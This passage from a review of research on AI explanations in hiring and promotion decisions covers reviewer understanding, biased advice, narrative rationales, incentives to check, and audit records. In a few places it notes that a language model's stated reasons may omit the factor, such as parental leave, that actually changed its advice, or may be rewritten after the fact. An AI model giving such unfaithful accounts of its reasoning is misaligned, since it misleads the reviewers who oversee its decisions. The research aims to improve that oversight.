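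Ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points for all three kinds of explanation, but understanding mostly did not improve. The table shows the managers' average number of correct answers out of five before and after they saw the explanation, grouped by self-rated knowledge of AI. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Explanation added | Low AI literacy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
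| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Model criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

The general criteria lowered understanding in every group, although managers rated the dashboard that included them more highly than the plain one. Random guessing among three options would average 1.67, so several of these scores are not far above chance.

The one clear gain, from 1.98 to 3.35, starts from an oddly low baseline. The other two groups with high AI literacy scored 2.29 and 2.48 with the same plain dashboard, a discrepancy Kalff and Simbeck point out. Still, 3.35 is easily the best score in the table and would be a sizeable improvement even on 2.48, so the list of important features probably did help these managers, but by less than the raw numbers suggest.

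Nobody saw the plain dashboard twice, so tiredness could explain part of the declines, although the managers who saw the important features didn't get worse overall. An explanation can also change the correct answer to a statement such as "The data foundation is known", which might make the second round harder.

In all three experimental groups, managers who rated their AI knowledge highly did worse on the plain dashboard than those who rated it low. An employer that chooses reviewers by asking who is comfortable with AI might not get the people who read the dashboard most accurately.

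The experiment tested whether managers understood a ranking, not whether they would reject a wrong one. But a manager who misreads the screen would find it harder to notice that the ranking is wrong.

### Explanations of biased advice

An explanation could also help by exposing a bad reason for an AI's recommendation. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* by asking people to predict occupations from short biographies. An AI made a recommendation, and the explanation highlighted the words that had supposedly influenced it. The biographies were not job applications, and the results do not cover applicants or employees.

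When the highlighted words were plainly linked to gender and had nothing to do with the job, such as "she", people overrode more of the recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes. When the words seemed relevant to the job, people accepted more of the incorrect recommendations that fitted those stereotypes. The highlights did not make people better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones in either case.

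An explanation of this type helps against bias only when the reviewer can recognize that the reason is a bad one. A reviewer would probably object if "female" were highlighted in Dana's file, but might well accept "continuous full-time service", even though that phrase can act as a proxy for sex. As the tests of stated reasons showed, a language model's explanation may also omit the factor that changed its answer.

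Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, tested counterfactual explanations attached to deliberately biased advice. Their 294 participants, recruited online, acted as hiring managers and made 60 choices between two applicants. Each applicant had a photograph and scores for experience, references, soft skills and education. Participants made the first 20 choices alone, the next 20 with AI recommendations, and the last 20 alone again.

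In 14 of each set of 20 pairs, a man competed with a woman. The supposed AI always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to others. Half the participants also saw an explanation such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B."

For these pairs, the explanation was false because the software chose by gender, so a higher education score would not have changed the recommendation. The explanation was also plausible, since the researchers always named a quality on which the losing candidate scored lower.

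Participants in the four groups followed the advice between 63% and 75% of the time on average, and the explanations made no significant difference to this or to trust. When participants were asked in an optional question at the end whether they had noticed anything about the tool, only 8 of the 294 mentioned a systematic bias. Others may have noticed one without reporting it, but 51 people tried to work out the AI's method, and they guessed at things like a special weight on education or a preference for the candidate on the left.

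In the last 20 choices, participants who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender that the AI had favoured. Those who had seen explanations shifted away from it and ended up favouring the other gender more than they had at the start.

Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have provoked resistance, perhaps because participants were vaguely aware that something was off. It is hard to see why that resistance would appear only after the AI was gone, since the same people had followed its advice at the usual rate. The result uses only the 130 participants who had seen equally qualified pairs both before and after, in four groups of 31 to 37. It was statistically clear (p = 0.003), but the groups were small and the direction was surprising, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Even if it is repeated, a shift against the other gender would not be a correction.

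### Seeing a pattern instead of a case

So few people noticed the bias partly because they saw it one pair at a time. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built a dashboard called FairAware that instead shows how a job-matching algorithm treats whole groups. One of its measures, the impact ratio, divides the share of a group that the algorithm suggests a vacancy to by the same share for the best-treated group. If the algorithm suggests a vacancy to 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. By a common rule, anything under 0.8 is a sign of discrimination.

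The team tested FairAware on 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers, using 10,000 artificial candidate records with planted biases. Participants had to pick an attribute, such as age, and name the group that fared worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly, 14 gave an unclear answer, typically "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong.

FairAware's 60% success rate and the hiring study's 8 out of 294 aren't directly comparable, because the tasks were very different. FairAware's users knew they were looking for bias, had worked through a tutorial, and could see the scores for each group. The hiring participants were choosing between candidates, and nobody had told them that the AI might be unfair. Even so, it makes sense that people find a group difference more easily in a display that compares groups, because an explanation of one recommendation, however accurate, doesn't show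 the others.

The FairAware users did not need to understand the measures to find the worst-treated group. Their median score on nine questions testing that understanding was 40% before they used the dashboard for its main tasks and 43% afterwards, and these scores didn't predict who found the right group. The strongest predictor was how long people spent on the task.

As with the German managers, the participants who felt most comfortable with the material weren't reliably the ones who understood it. Their self-rated understanding of the tool correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26) and much more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51). HR employees did no better than job seekers.

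### When prose comes with the advice

An HR assistant will most likely give explanations in sentences, so experiments on narrative explanations test the format closest to its normal output. Two recent experiments of this kind were outside personnel work.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people short descriptions of real individuals, each with a prediction from GPT-4o. Half judged whether a student had passed a course, and the other half whether someone earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o was right roughly 67% to 69% of the time about the students and 72% to 76% about income. After some practice, each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

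Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also got a narrative explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to keep people from skipping it.

None of the explanations significantly changed participants' accuracy, but they followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The mildly persuasive explanation had a similar but less certain effect. The extremely persuasive one had a weaker effect, perhaps because the salesmanship put people off. The neutral explanation, which is the kind an HR assistant ordinarily writes, was thus the most effective at getting people to agree.

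People followed both correct and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. This is the same direction as in the 100-case example. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis of why greater reliance hadn't produced better decisions, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

Arithmetic explains why accuracy barely moved. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people become 5 percentage points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong, accuracy rises by only 2 points (0.70 × 5 − 0.30 × 5). An experiment of this size could easily miss such a change. The result therefore makes a large benefit from narratives unlikely, but doesn't rule out a small effect on accuracy.

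The other experiment used real decisions. For *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ventures with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether to advance 48 health projects to the next round. They worked alone, with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

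Evaluators who saw AI advice were 19% more likely to make the decision the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. They also made better decisions than those who worked alone. Adding written rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI, but did not improve their decisions beyond what the recommendations alone achieved. Evaluators tended to go along with rationales that were persuasive and consistent across criteria. Lane and colleagues also report signs that rationales may have led people to reject promising but unconventional projects.

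*The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier paper on this experiment, focused on how often evaluators followed the advice. For criteria that called for personal judgment, they followed recommendations with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than those without one. For criteria they could check against facts, the rationale made no significant difference. The 2025 version adds a comparison of decision quality, which found that following the recommendations more often did not lead to better decisions.

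A still later version seems to exist, but the only available account is second-hand. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an August 2026 article by the technology consultancy Okoone, describes a comparison of evaluators' decisions with the verdicts of four experts. It reports that recommendations alone brought evaluators closer to the experts, but recommendations with rationales did not, because the rationales led evaluators to reject more projects that the experts would have advanced. This result is less favorable to explanations than the 2025 version, in which evaluators did better with either kind of advice than alone.

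Okoone also reports that people agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time with either kind of advice, compared with 54% for people working alone. If that is right, an organisation that monitored only agreement would have concluded that the rationales had no effect, even though its evaluators were rejecting more good projects.

Dana's promotion depends mostly on personal judgment, which is where the earlier paper found that prose carried the most weight.

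### Where explanations have helped

Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that people who had AI predictions with explanations did better than people with no AI, but no better than people who had the predictions alone. If a vendor supports its claim that "explainable AI" improves decisions by comparing its users with people who had no AI, the predictions may have produced the entire improvement.

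*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that explanations from the AI made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

Averages like these can hide cases where explanations work. In 2024, Leichtmann and colleagues published a mushroom-picking experiment held at a public art festival. Visitors used an AI to help them decide which mushrooms were safe to eat, and explanations improved their decisions.

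Counterfactuals did better in a clinical test than in Kuhl and Bush's hiring task. Lee and Chew (2023) had therapists and lay people judge how well stroke patients performed an exercise. Participants accepted 21% fewer of the AI's wrong assessments with counterfactual explanations than with explanations that only highlighted the important features. The study had just 17 participants, and it compared only two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show how people would have done without any explanation.

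Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offer the most useful account of when explanations help. Their participants solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but following a drawn route takes seconds, and a wall across it is easy to see. When the mazes were hard and the explanation made the AI's answer quick to check, over-reliance fell. When the explanation itself took a lot of work to check, participants had little reason to check it.

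Each of these tasks had a right answer, and participants had the evidence for it in front of them. They could compare the explanation with the mushroom, the patient's movement or the walls of the maze. The main argument of *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) is that an explanation helps people decide well only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer.

SQLucid, the database interface that links its explanation to the query, fits the same description. So does the strongest result among the German HR managers, since managers can check a list of the features behind a ranking against the applicants' details on the same screen, which they can't do with a description of the model's general criteria.

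By this standard, a reviewer has a good chance of catching a wrong turnover figure if it has a source trace, and a fair chance of catching "Dana has not completed the leadership course" if the training record is one click away. He has nothing to check "Dana lacks strategic vision" against. He can check only part of the explanation for a resignation score. He can confirm that the employee's pay is below the median, but not that this should add 17.5 points to her risk.

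Explanations may also help with bias if they address it directly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that fairness explanations made decisions fairer in an online experiment on parole. The researchers simulated both the AI's recommendations and its explanations to control the size and direction of the bias, which they acknowledge limits how far the findings apply to real systems. An employer would first have to solve the harder problem of getting an explanation that identifies the bias correctly.

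Understanding a model better doesn't always change people's decisions, either. Martens and colleagues (2025) found that people understood a model's reasoning much better from a narrative than from raw SHAP values, but according to Marusich and colleagues, this made no difference to whether they agreed with the AI.

### From applicants to employees

Almost all participants in these experiments spent a few minutes judging strangers from a page or less of information. Dana's manager, by contrast, has worked with her for four years. No published experiment seems to have tested whether explanations help managers catch errors about people they know, so the answer has to come from reasoning about how the two situations differ.

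The best argument for expecting better results is that the manager can check reasons that a stranger can't. If the assistant cites "limited leadership experience" but the manager watched Dana spend six months running a project that nobody entered in the system, he will reject the advice. Without that reason, he might have assumed that the AI had information he lacked.

In the 100-case example, suppose that 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations rest on a claim the manager knows to be false, and that the explanation states the claim. He might catch 7 of those 8. If he catches only 15% of the other 12, as before, that adds about 2, for a total of 9. He would have caught 8 without explanations, and reviewers who don't know the employees caught 3. The result depends almost entirely on how many errors he can recognise from the explanation, and nobody has measured that.

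Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis gives this argument some support. People working with AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A manager who has observed a team member first-hand for years may well judge that person better than the AI does.

The experiments give little reason to trust professional experience as a protection. Hiring experience made no detectable difference in Wilson and colleagues' study, HR employees did no better than job seekers with FairAware, and *The Narrative AI Advantage* found much the same effects among its 72 experts as among its 156 other evaluators. However, none of those people had private information about the case in front of them, so these results don't show whether knowing the employee helps.

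Familiarity can also make an explanation more convincing than it should be, a problem that a recruiter reading a stranger's resume doesn't face. Much of Dana's file consists of reviews by her manager. If he wrote in 2024 that she "needs to be more visible", the assistant may give low visibility as a reason against promoting her in 2026. He will find that persuasive because it is his own opinion, and he may feel that an independent system has confirmed it.

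A manager may also have a view before he asks the AI. He may want to keep a good worker in her present role or avoid a difficult conversation, whereas participants in an online experiment have no stake in which invented candidate wins. An explanation that suits him saves him the trouble of writing his own. He is then less at risk of being misled by the AI than of accepting a weak reason because it supports what he already planned to do.

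The experiments probably exaggerate the AI's influence, because Wilson and colleagues and Kuhl and Bush deliberately used candidates who were close in quality, where a bias shows most clearly. When candidates are nearly tied, reviewers have little reason to resist a recommendation. If Dana were plainly the strongest person on the team, reviewers would be more likely to oppose advice against her. But promotion decisions are often close, and a tool that changes only the close ones can still affect who gets ahead over several years.

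Other features of the experiments probably made it easier for participants to catch errors than it would be for managers at work. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to learn when the AI was unreliable. A manager who turns Dana down never finds out how she would have done in the job. If the assistant advises "not yet" too often, he could follow it for years without noticing any errors.

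The experiments apply most directly to reviewers who don't know the employee. In a large company, an HR professional may check 60 promotion recommendations from departments she rarely visits, with a file, a rating and an assistant's summary for each. She has a little more information than the participants who screened resumes, and perhaps no more time. A fluent rationale is likely to affect her much as it affected them. If Dana's manager has already agreed with the assistant, the HR professional sees two opinions that may both come from the same sentence in an old review.

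## What makes reviewers check more carefully

An explanation can help a reviewer catch a mistake only if the reviewer bothers to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran the maze experiments, treat checking as a choice in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They apply a framework from behavioural economics in which people weigh what they might gain by engaging with a task against the effort it takes. People who engage either do the task alone or verify the AI's answer, sometimes with the help of an explanation, while those who don't engage accept the answer.

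### Checking as a sum in minutes

Suppose the HR assistant tells Dana's manager that Dana hasn't completed the leadership course. He believes that about 5% of such statements are wrong, and that if he acted on a wrong one, he would spend 40 minutes correcting the mistake later. Checking would therefore save him an average of 2 minutes (0.05 × 40). Finding the training record takes 5 minutes, so he doesn't check. The table shows how two changes to the assistant would affect his choice.

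| What the assistant provides | Believed chance of error | Average saving from a check | Time to check | Does he check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement alone | 5% | 2 min | 5 min | No |
| A direct link to the training record | 5% | 2 min | 1 min | Yes |
| The link and a fluent rationale | 2% | 0.8 min | 1 min | No |

The rationale stops the reviewer from checking, even though checking is as easy as before. If 5% of the statements are still wrong, the reviewer saves one minute per statement by not checking but loses an average of two.

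Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments because they didn't make the AI's answer any easier to verify.

The minutes are invented, and real managers don't do this arithmetic, but in practice it matters that a check may miss the error. If the manager would notice only half of the mistakes in a training record, the average saving falls to 1 minute, and even opening the direct link is barely worth the time.

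The 40 minutes also cover only the manager's loss, not Dana's. A missed promotion could cost her years of higher pay, but that affects his choice only if he cares about it or his employer holds him accountable for it. If the company put the total harm of a missed error at 40 hours, a 5-minute check that reliably found errors would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an error was above about 0.2%. The company therefore has good reason to want far more checking than its managers would choose on their own.

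### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people check less when they think errors are rare, a more accurate AI should get less scrutiny. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters hired through an online freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD skills survey that included a maths test, so he knew which decisions were right. The results concern job applicants rather than existing employees.

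Some recruiters worked without AI. The others had an AI that was right in over 99%, about 85% or about 75% of cases, depending on their group, and their instructions stated its accuracy. After 12 practice applications with feedback, the recruiters judged 32 without feedback, for a bonus of up to $20 based on accuracy. The main analysis leaves out 19 people who failed an attention check. The table's figures for the AI groups are estimates adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

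| Help received | Seconds per application | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 72% |
| AI that was right 75% of the time | 30 | 75% |
| AI that was right 85% of the time | 19 | 74% |
| AI that was right over 99% of the time | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 50% longer on each application than those who worked alone. They didn't open significantly more sections of the applications, so they seem mainly to have spent longer on the sections they did open.

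Dell'Acqua's best-known conclusion is that the weaker AI led to better decisions than the 85% one. The evidence for this is much less strong than the evidence about time. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a 10-point scale that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, the gap was about 0.2 points and close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

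Recruiters with the better AI followed its recommendations about 74% of the time. If they had followed every one, about 85% of their decisions would have been right instead of 74%, so their overrides did more harm than good. The description of these recruiters as "asleep" is therefore also incomplete.

Dell'Acqua also offers a mathematical model of how a better AI could lead to worse decisions. Suppose a full check always reveals the truth, and a reviewer thinks it is worth the effort only when the risk of error is above 10%. If the AI leaves a 15% risk, she checks and is always right. If a better AI leaves a 5% risk, she accepts its answer and is wrong 5% of the time. The result depends on very reliable checks, but the recruiters who worked alone were right only 72% of the time.

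The result on review time supports telling reviewers how often the assistant is wrong on the type of question they asked, though an employer shouldn't go as far as buying a worse assistant to keep its managers alert. If the assistant gives a turnover figure and a verdict on Dana in the same confident tone, her manager has no reason to spend longer checking the verdict.

### Warnings about errors and reminders of responsibility

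A general warning is easier to provide than a measured error rate. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested such a warning on 93 people playing HR professionals, about 90% of them full-time students. In each of two tasks, participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that showed ratings supposedly from an AI.

The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who did not meet an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

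One group received basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking all the relevant information was essential. A third group read that they were responsible for the decision under EU data protection law and would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

In the first task, the people warned about errors opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed ratings, compared with 8.3 in the group with basic instructions. In the second, they spent 32 seconds on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15. The warning made no clear difference to most other measures of checking, and the reminder of responsibility made no clear difference to any.

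Neither message improved the choices. The average number of suitable applicants selected, out of five, was:

| Instructions | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The basic group already chose more than four of the five correctly, which left little room for improvement, and groups of about 30 are too small to show a modest benefit. Still, people who read the warning rated their own decisions higher than the basic group did (4.26 versus 3.72 on a five-point scale). An employer that issued such a warning and then surveyed its reviewers could easily conclude that the warning had worked.

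Kupfer and colleagues suggest one reason the reminder failed. In earlier research, people performed better when they had to answer for how they reached a decision, but not when they had to answer for its outcome. Asking Dana's manager "Which of her records did you open?" may therefore be more useful than asking "Do you accept responsibility for this decision?"

*The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) analyses how people searched the dashboard. Its sample and design match those of Kupfer and colleagues, so this is evidently the same experiment and not independent confirmation. In 31 of the 186 selections, participants opened no applicant's details, and all 31 contained a mistake. Participants paid the most attention to the applicant the dashboard ranked first, and those who divided their attention more evenly chose better.

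That doesn't prove that making everyone open more pages would help. Conscientious people may both open more pages and make better choices, and a reviewer who has to open ten pages can click through them without reading.

### Oversight on a recruiting platform

Reviewers on a real platform can have more influence than reviewers in a dashboard experiment, because they can look for people the AI left out. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer. They analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. For each one, an AI suggested 100 people from a database of CVs. The recruiter could look through the suggestions or skip them and search the database. Recruiters then typically contacted 15 to 25 people. The search results hid names, photographs and gender.

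Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by dividing the share of women in the database whom the recruiters contacted by the same share for men. This ratio is much like FairAware's impact ratio.

| People contacted | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top suggestions, if contacted automatically | 0.70 |
| Recruiters' choices when they skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters' choices when they looked at the list first | 0.85 |
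| Part of these chosen from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Part of these found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

When recruiters used the list, their choices from it were more balanced than the AI's top suggestions for the same vacancies, which had a ratio of 0.71. After they added people from their own searches, the gap from parity was about half what the AI alone would have produced. Across all vacancies, recruiters still contacted men at a higher rate than women in 85% of job categories.

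The comparison between 0.81 and 0.85 is less reliable because recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to consult the AI, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed. The vacancies where they used the list may therefore have differed from the others in ways that affected the ratio. The measure also compares the people contacted with everyone available in the database, not just those qualified for the job, so a ratio below 1 doesn't show how much of the gap was unfair.

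Balance improved as recruiters looked more closely. When they used the list, the ratio was 0.73 for people whose summaries they saw, 0.78 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny is the likely reason, although recruiters may also have been aiming for a diverse shortlist. They also suggest that heavier workloads in busy months could explain why the ratios varied over time, but they didn't test this.

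These people were potential applicants, not existing employees. The main lesson for promotions is that HR staff need to be able to search beyond the assistant's shortlist. If the assistant leaves Dana out, a reviewer could check the explanation for every name on the list and not learn that she was missing.

### When people would rather not know

An explanation takes effort to read, and it may also reveal something the reader would prefer not to face. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers and decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. An AI predicted each borrower's risk of default. When explanations showed that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most money.

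However, when participants' own bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided the explanations. These participants could earn $1 if the loan was repaid, while the others got a fixed 50 cents, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper. The summary reports an increase of 8.8 percentage points in people avoiding explanations.

Participants' avoidance of the explanations faded when Chan presented them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details. This suggests that participants were avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than the effort of reading, since financial explanations take effort to read too. In a second experiment, people also undervalued explanations that would have added to what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate.

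Deciding on a colleague's promotion is very different from lending to strangers, but managers have incentives too. A manager with a bonus for keeping absence low may prefer not to learn that the AI assistant marked an employee down for parental leave. If he has to click "Why?" to see the reasons, he can choose not to. An employer could show the main reasons by default and have someone with no stake in the result look for patterns across many decisions. Neither step would help if the stated reasons omitted the leave.

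Reading the reasons can also lead people to reject good advice. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company whose employees decided how many products to send to each store. When employees felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more recommendations and performed better with an algorithm they couldn't interpret than with an interpretable one of similar quality.

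Interviews suggested that some employees overestimated how well they understood the interpretable algorithm and so rejected sound recommendations. They were more willing to accept the other algorithm because respected colleagues had helped develop and test it.

Dana's manager could make the same mistake with a readable points table for resignation risk. He might dismiss the ten points for a long wait since her last promotion because "Dana isn't like that", even if such a wait predicts resignations well. But accepting the algorithm's advice more often helped the fashion company because the advice was good, and the same trust in a biased promotion assistant would do harm.

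### Remedies and their costs

Most of the evidence on how to improve checking comes from outside HR, and some remedies have only indirect support. The effort account still helps to compare them, because each remedy changes how likely the reviewer thinks an error is, how much work checking takes, or what the reviewer stands to lose.

Some of the most direct evidence supports **judging before seeing the AI's advice**. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) used a task about the nutritional content of meals to test several ways of making people think before relying on an AI, including having them decide first. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. In personnel selection, Kupfer and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people who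 saw an automated ranking before studying the applicants were less satisfied with their decision than people who saw it afterwards, though this doesn't show that their decisions were less accurate.

If an independent judgment takes 10 minutes, an HR professional with 60 promotion recommendations needs 10 hours, which may cancel out the time the assistant was supposed to save. Writing a one-minute note for each, with a provisional answer and the main reason, would take one hour. Once the manager has written down his first answer, he may defend it against good advice, especially if he had made up his mind about Dana long before.

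**Displaying uncertainty** can direct effort to where it is most useful. Suppose the assistant's past record shows that 10 of the 60 recommendations have a 20% chance of being wrong and the other 50 have a 2% chance. That makes three expected errors, two of them among the 10 doubtful cases. With reliable 5-minute checks and 40 minutes lost per missed error, the results would be:

| Cases checked | Time spent | Loss avoided on average |
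|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 300 min | 120 min |
| The 10 doubtful ones | 50 min | 80 min |

Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent longer when they knew that their AI made more mistakes, although he gave them one overall figure rather than one for each case. The main difficulty with giving a percentage for each case is collecting enough past cases with known outcomes to estimate it. There may be no such cases for promotion advice. A language model can write "I am 90% confident" without them, and it might express the same confidence in a recommendation that parental leave had influenced. Separate percentages would also make the reviewer less likely to find one remaining error among 50 cases that looked safe.

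**A specific verification task** replaces "please review carefully" with an instruction such as "open Dana's 2024 review and confirm whether she led a project", so reviewers spend less effort deciding what to check. It would at least rule out selections like the 31 in which nobody opened any details. Checking each fact takes perhaps a minute, so three facts for each of 60 employees would take three hours. Reviewers may also mark a check as done without looking, or ignore everything that isn't on the list.

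Beck and colleagues required people to enter a corrected value only when they disagreed with the supposed AI. This requirement made accepting the AI's answer easier than rejecting it, and led people to miss more errors. A promotion form should require the same check whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the advice.

**Showing evidence for and against** a recommendation might counteract a fluent one-sided rationale, which can make an error seem less likely without giving reviewers anything to check. Dana's manager might see "no formal leadership role" beside "coordinated a six-month project, according to her 2024 review", with a link to each source. The case for this rests mostly on reasoning. Showing both sides doubles the reading, and a language model can write an equally polished paragraph for each side even when nearly all the evidence points one way. Reviewers will also reject some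 good advice because the points against it persuade them.

**Training** probably works better when people experience the AI's mistakes than when they only read about them. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier studies, outside personnel selection, in which people who had encountered system errors checked more afterwards. Their own written warning, a very brief form of training, increased some checking but didn't improve the choices. HR could give managers practice files with known errors, then tell them which errors they missed. Two hours of training for each of 200 managers would take 400 working hours, plus the time to prepare the files, and a new model might make different mistakes.

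**Time and authority to overrule the assistant** allow a reviewer to act on an error. The Jobindex recruiters could reject any suggestion, ignore the whole list and search for other people. Their choices were more balanced than the AI's, although the study didn't separate the effect of this freedom from that of the recruiters' skill. Checking 60 recommendations for five minutes each takes five hours of paid time, and an employer that also rewards fast turnaround probably won't get that much checking.

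Reviewers who are free to overrule the AI can also reject good advice, as the recruiters with the 85% AI did. An employer can discourage careless overrides by asking for a short reason, but it should also ask for one when a reviewer accepts the advice. If an override takes a 30-minute form and a director's signature while acceptance takes one click, Dana's manager may find the mistake in her file and still let the recommendation stand.

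## Records that let a decision be checked later

When a reviewer lets a mistaken recommendation stand, the next chance to catch it may come months later, after a complaint or an audit. Suppose the assistant advised against promoting Dana in March 2026, and in October somebody in HR asks it why. The assistant will probably give a fluent and specific reply, but it will write that reply in October, and the reply may have little to do with what produced the advice in March.

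### Why asking again gives a new answer

By October, Dana has finished the leadership course and received another review, in July. An assistant that reads live data could cite that review to explain the advice it gave in March. The supplier may also have replaced the language model, or the vendor may have rewritten its instructions. Roy and colleagues point out that a change to the model, prompt, screening rules or permissions can alter the behaviour an employer relied on when it approved a system.

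Repeating a question could produce a different answer even if nothing had changed. In the invented parental-leave test, the assistant said yes in half of its runs on the same file, so anyone who asked again would have an even chance of getting the opposite advice. Vendors can reduce this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software pick the most likely next piece of text each time. Roy and colleagues used that setting but still ran each resume 20 times to allow for variation between calls.

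The October question also includes the fact that the advice was negative, so the model writes reasons that suit a refusal. If the vendor saved the March chat, the assistant can summarise what it wrote then, but HR should read the chat itself because somebody would have to check the summary too.

### What a decision record contains

A decision record has to preserve the basis of the advice on the day, along with what the reviewer did with it. Dana's might look like this:

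| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "Should I promote Dana?", 12 March 2026, with the earlier messages in the chat |
| Asker's permissions | Line manager, with access to his own team's reviews, absence and training |
| Records as they then stood | Reviews for 2024 and 2025; no leadership course; 130 days of absence; promotion criteria of January 2026 |
| Generated query | Full text of the query that fetched the absence and training data, with the rows it returned |
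| Model and prompt version | Supplier's exact model name, version 14 of the vendor's instructions, temperature setting |
| Output | "Not yet. Dana has limited leadership experience and has not completed the leadership course." |
| Reviewer's action | Opened the 2025 review, did not open the absence record, declined the promotion |
| Reviewer's own reasons | "Her sales results need another good year." |

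With this record, an auditor could look up the 130 days and find that all of them were parental leave. The assistant's answer doesn't mention absence, but the query shows that the model received the figure. The auditor could then remove the leave from a copy of the stored file and run the question many times, as in the change-one-fact test. Once the supplier retires the March model, the auditor can still see what information the model had, but can't test how it used that information. An employer that wants to know this would therefore need to test a sample of cases while the model is in service.

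The manager's reason in the last row concerns sales, but the assistant never mentioned sales and the stored records include no sales figures. The record therefore also needs a copy of any evidence the reviewer relied on. If the manager had instead pasted in the assistant's sentence about leadership, the record would contain the assistant's opinion twice.

A dated record of the assistant's stated reasons proves when it gave them and stops anyone from replacing them with better ones months later. For the same reason, the system should add corrections as new, dated entries and leave the original in place. Storing the reasons doesn't make them a faithful account of how the assistant reached its output.

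### Keeping exceptions apart from findings

Suppose the company requires the leadership course for promotion, and three people apply:

| Employee | Evidence | Assessment | Authorised exception | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | Certificate from May 2025 | Met | None | Promoted |
| Lena | No certificate | Not met | HR director waived the course because it was full until June | Promoted |
| Dana | No certificate | Not met | None | Not promoted |

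If a system stored only "requirement satisfied: yes" for Omar and Lena, their cases would look identical. Dana's case would then look like the ordinary result of a rule, even though Lena lacked the same certificate and was promoted. There may be a good reason for the difference, but nobody could ask for it without knowing about the waiver.

Roy and colleagues recommend that a system keep evidence, assessments, authorised interventions and decisions distinguishable. If the record merges them, a reviewer can't tell whether a candidate had the required qualification, received a permitted exception or benefited from an error. Their argument concerns applicants, but it applies just as well to promotions. They say nobody has yet established whether such records help reviewers detect and correct failures.

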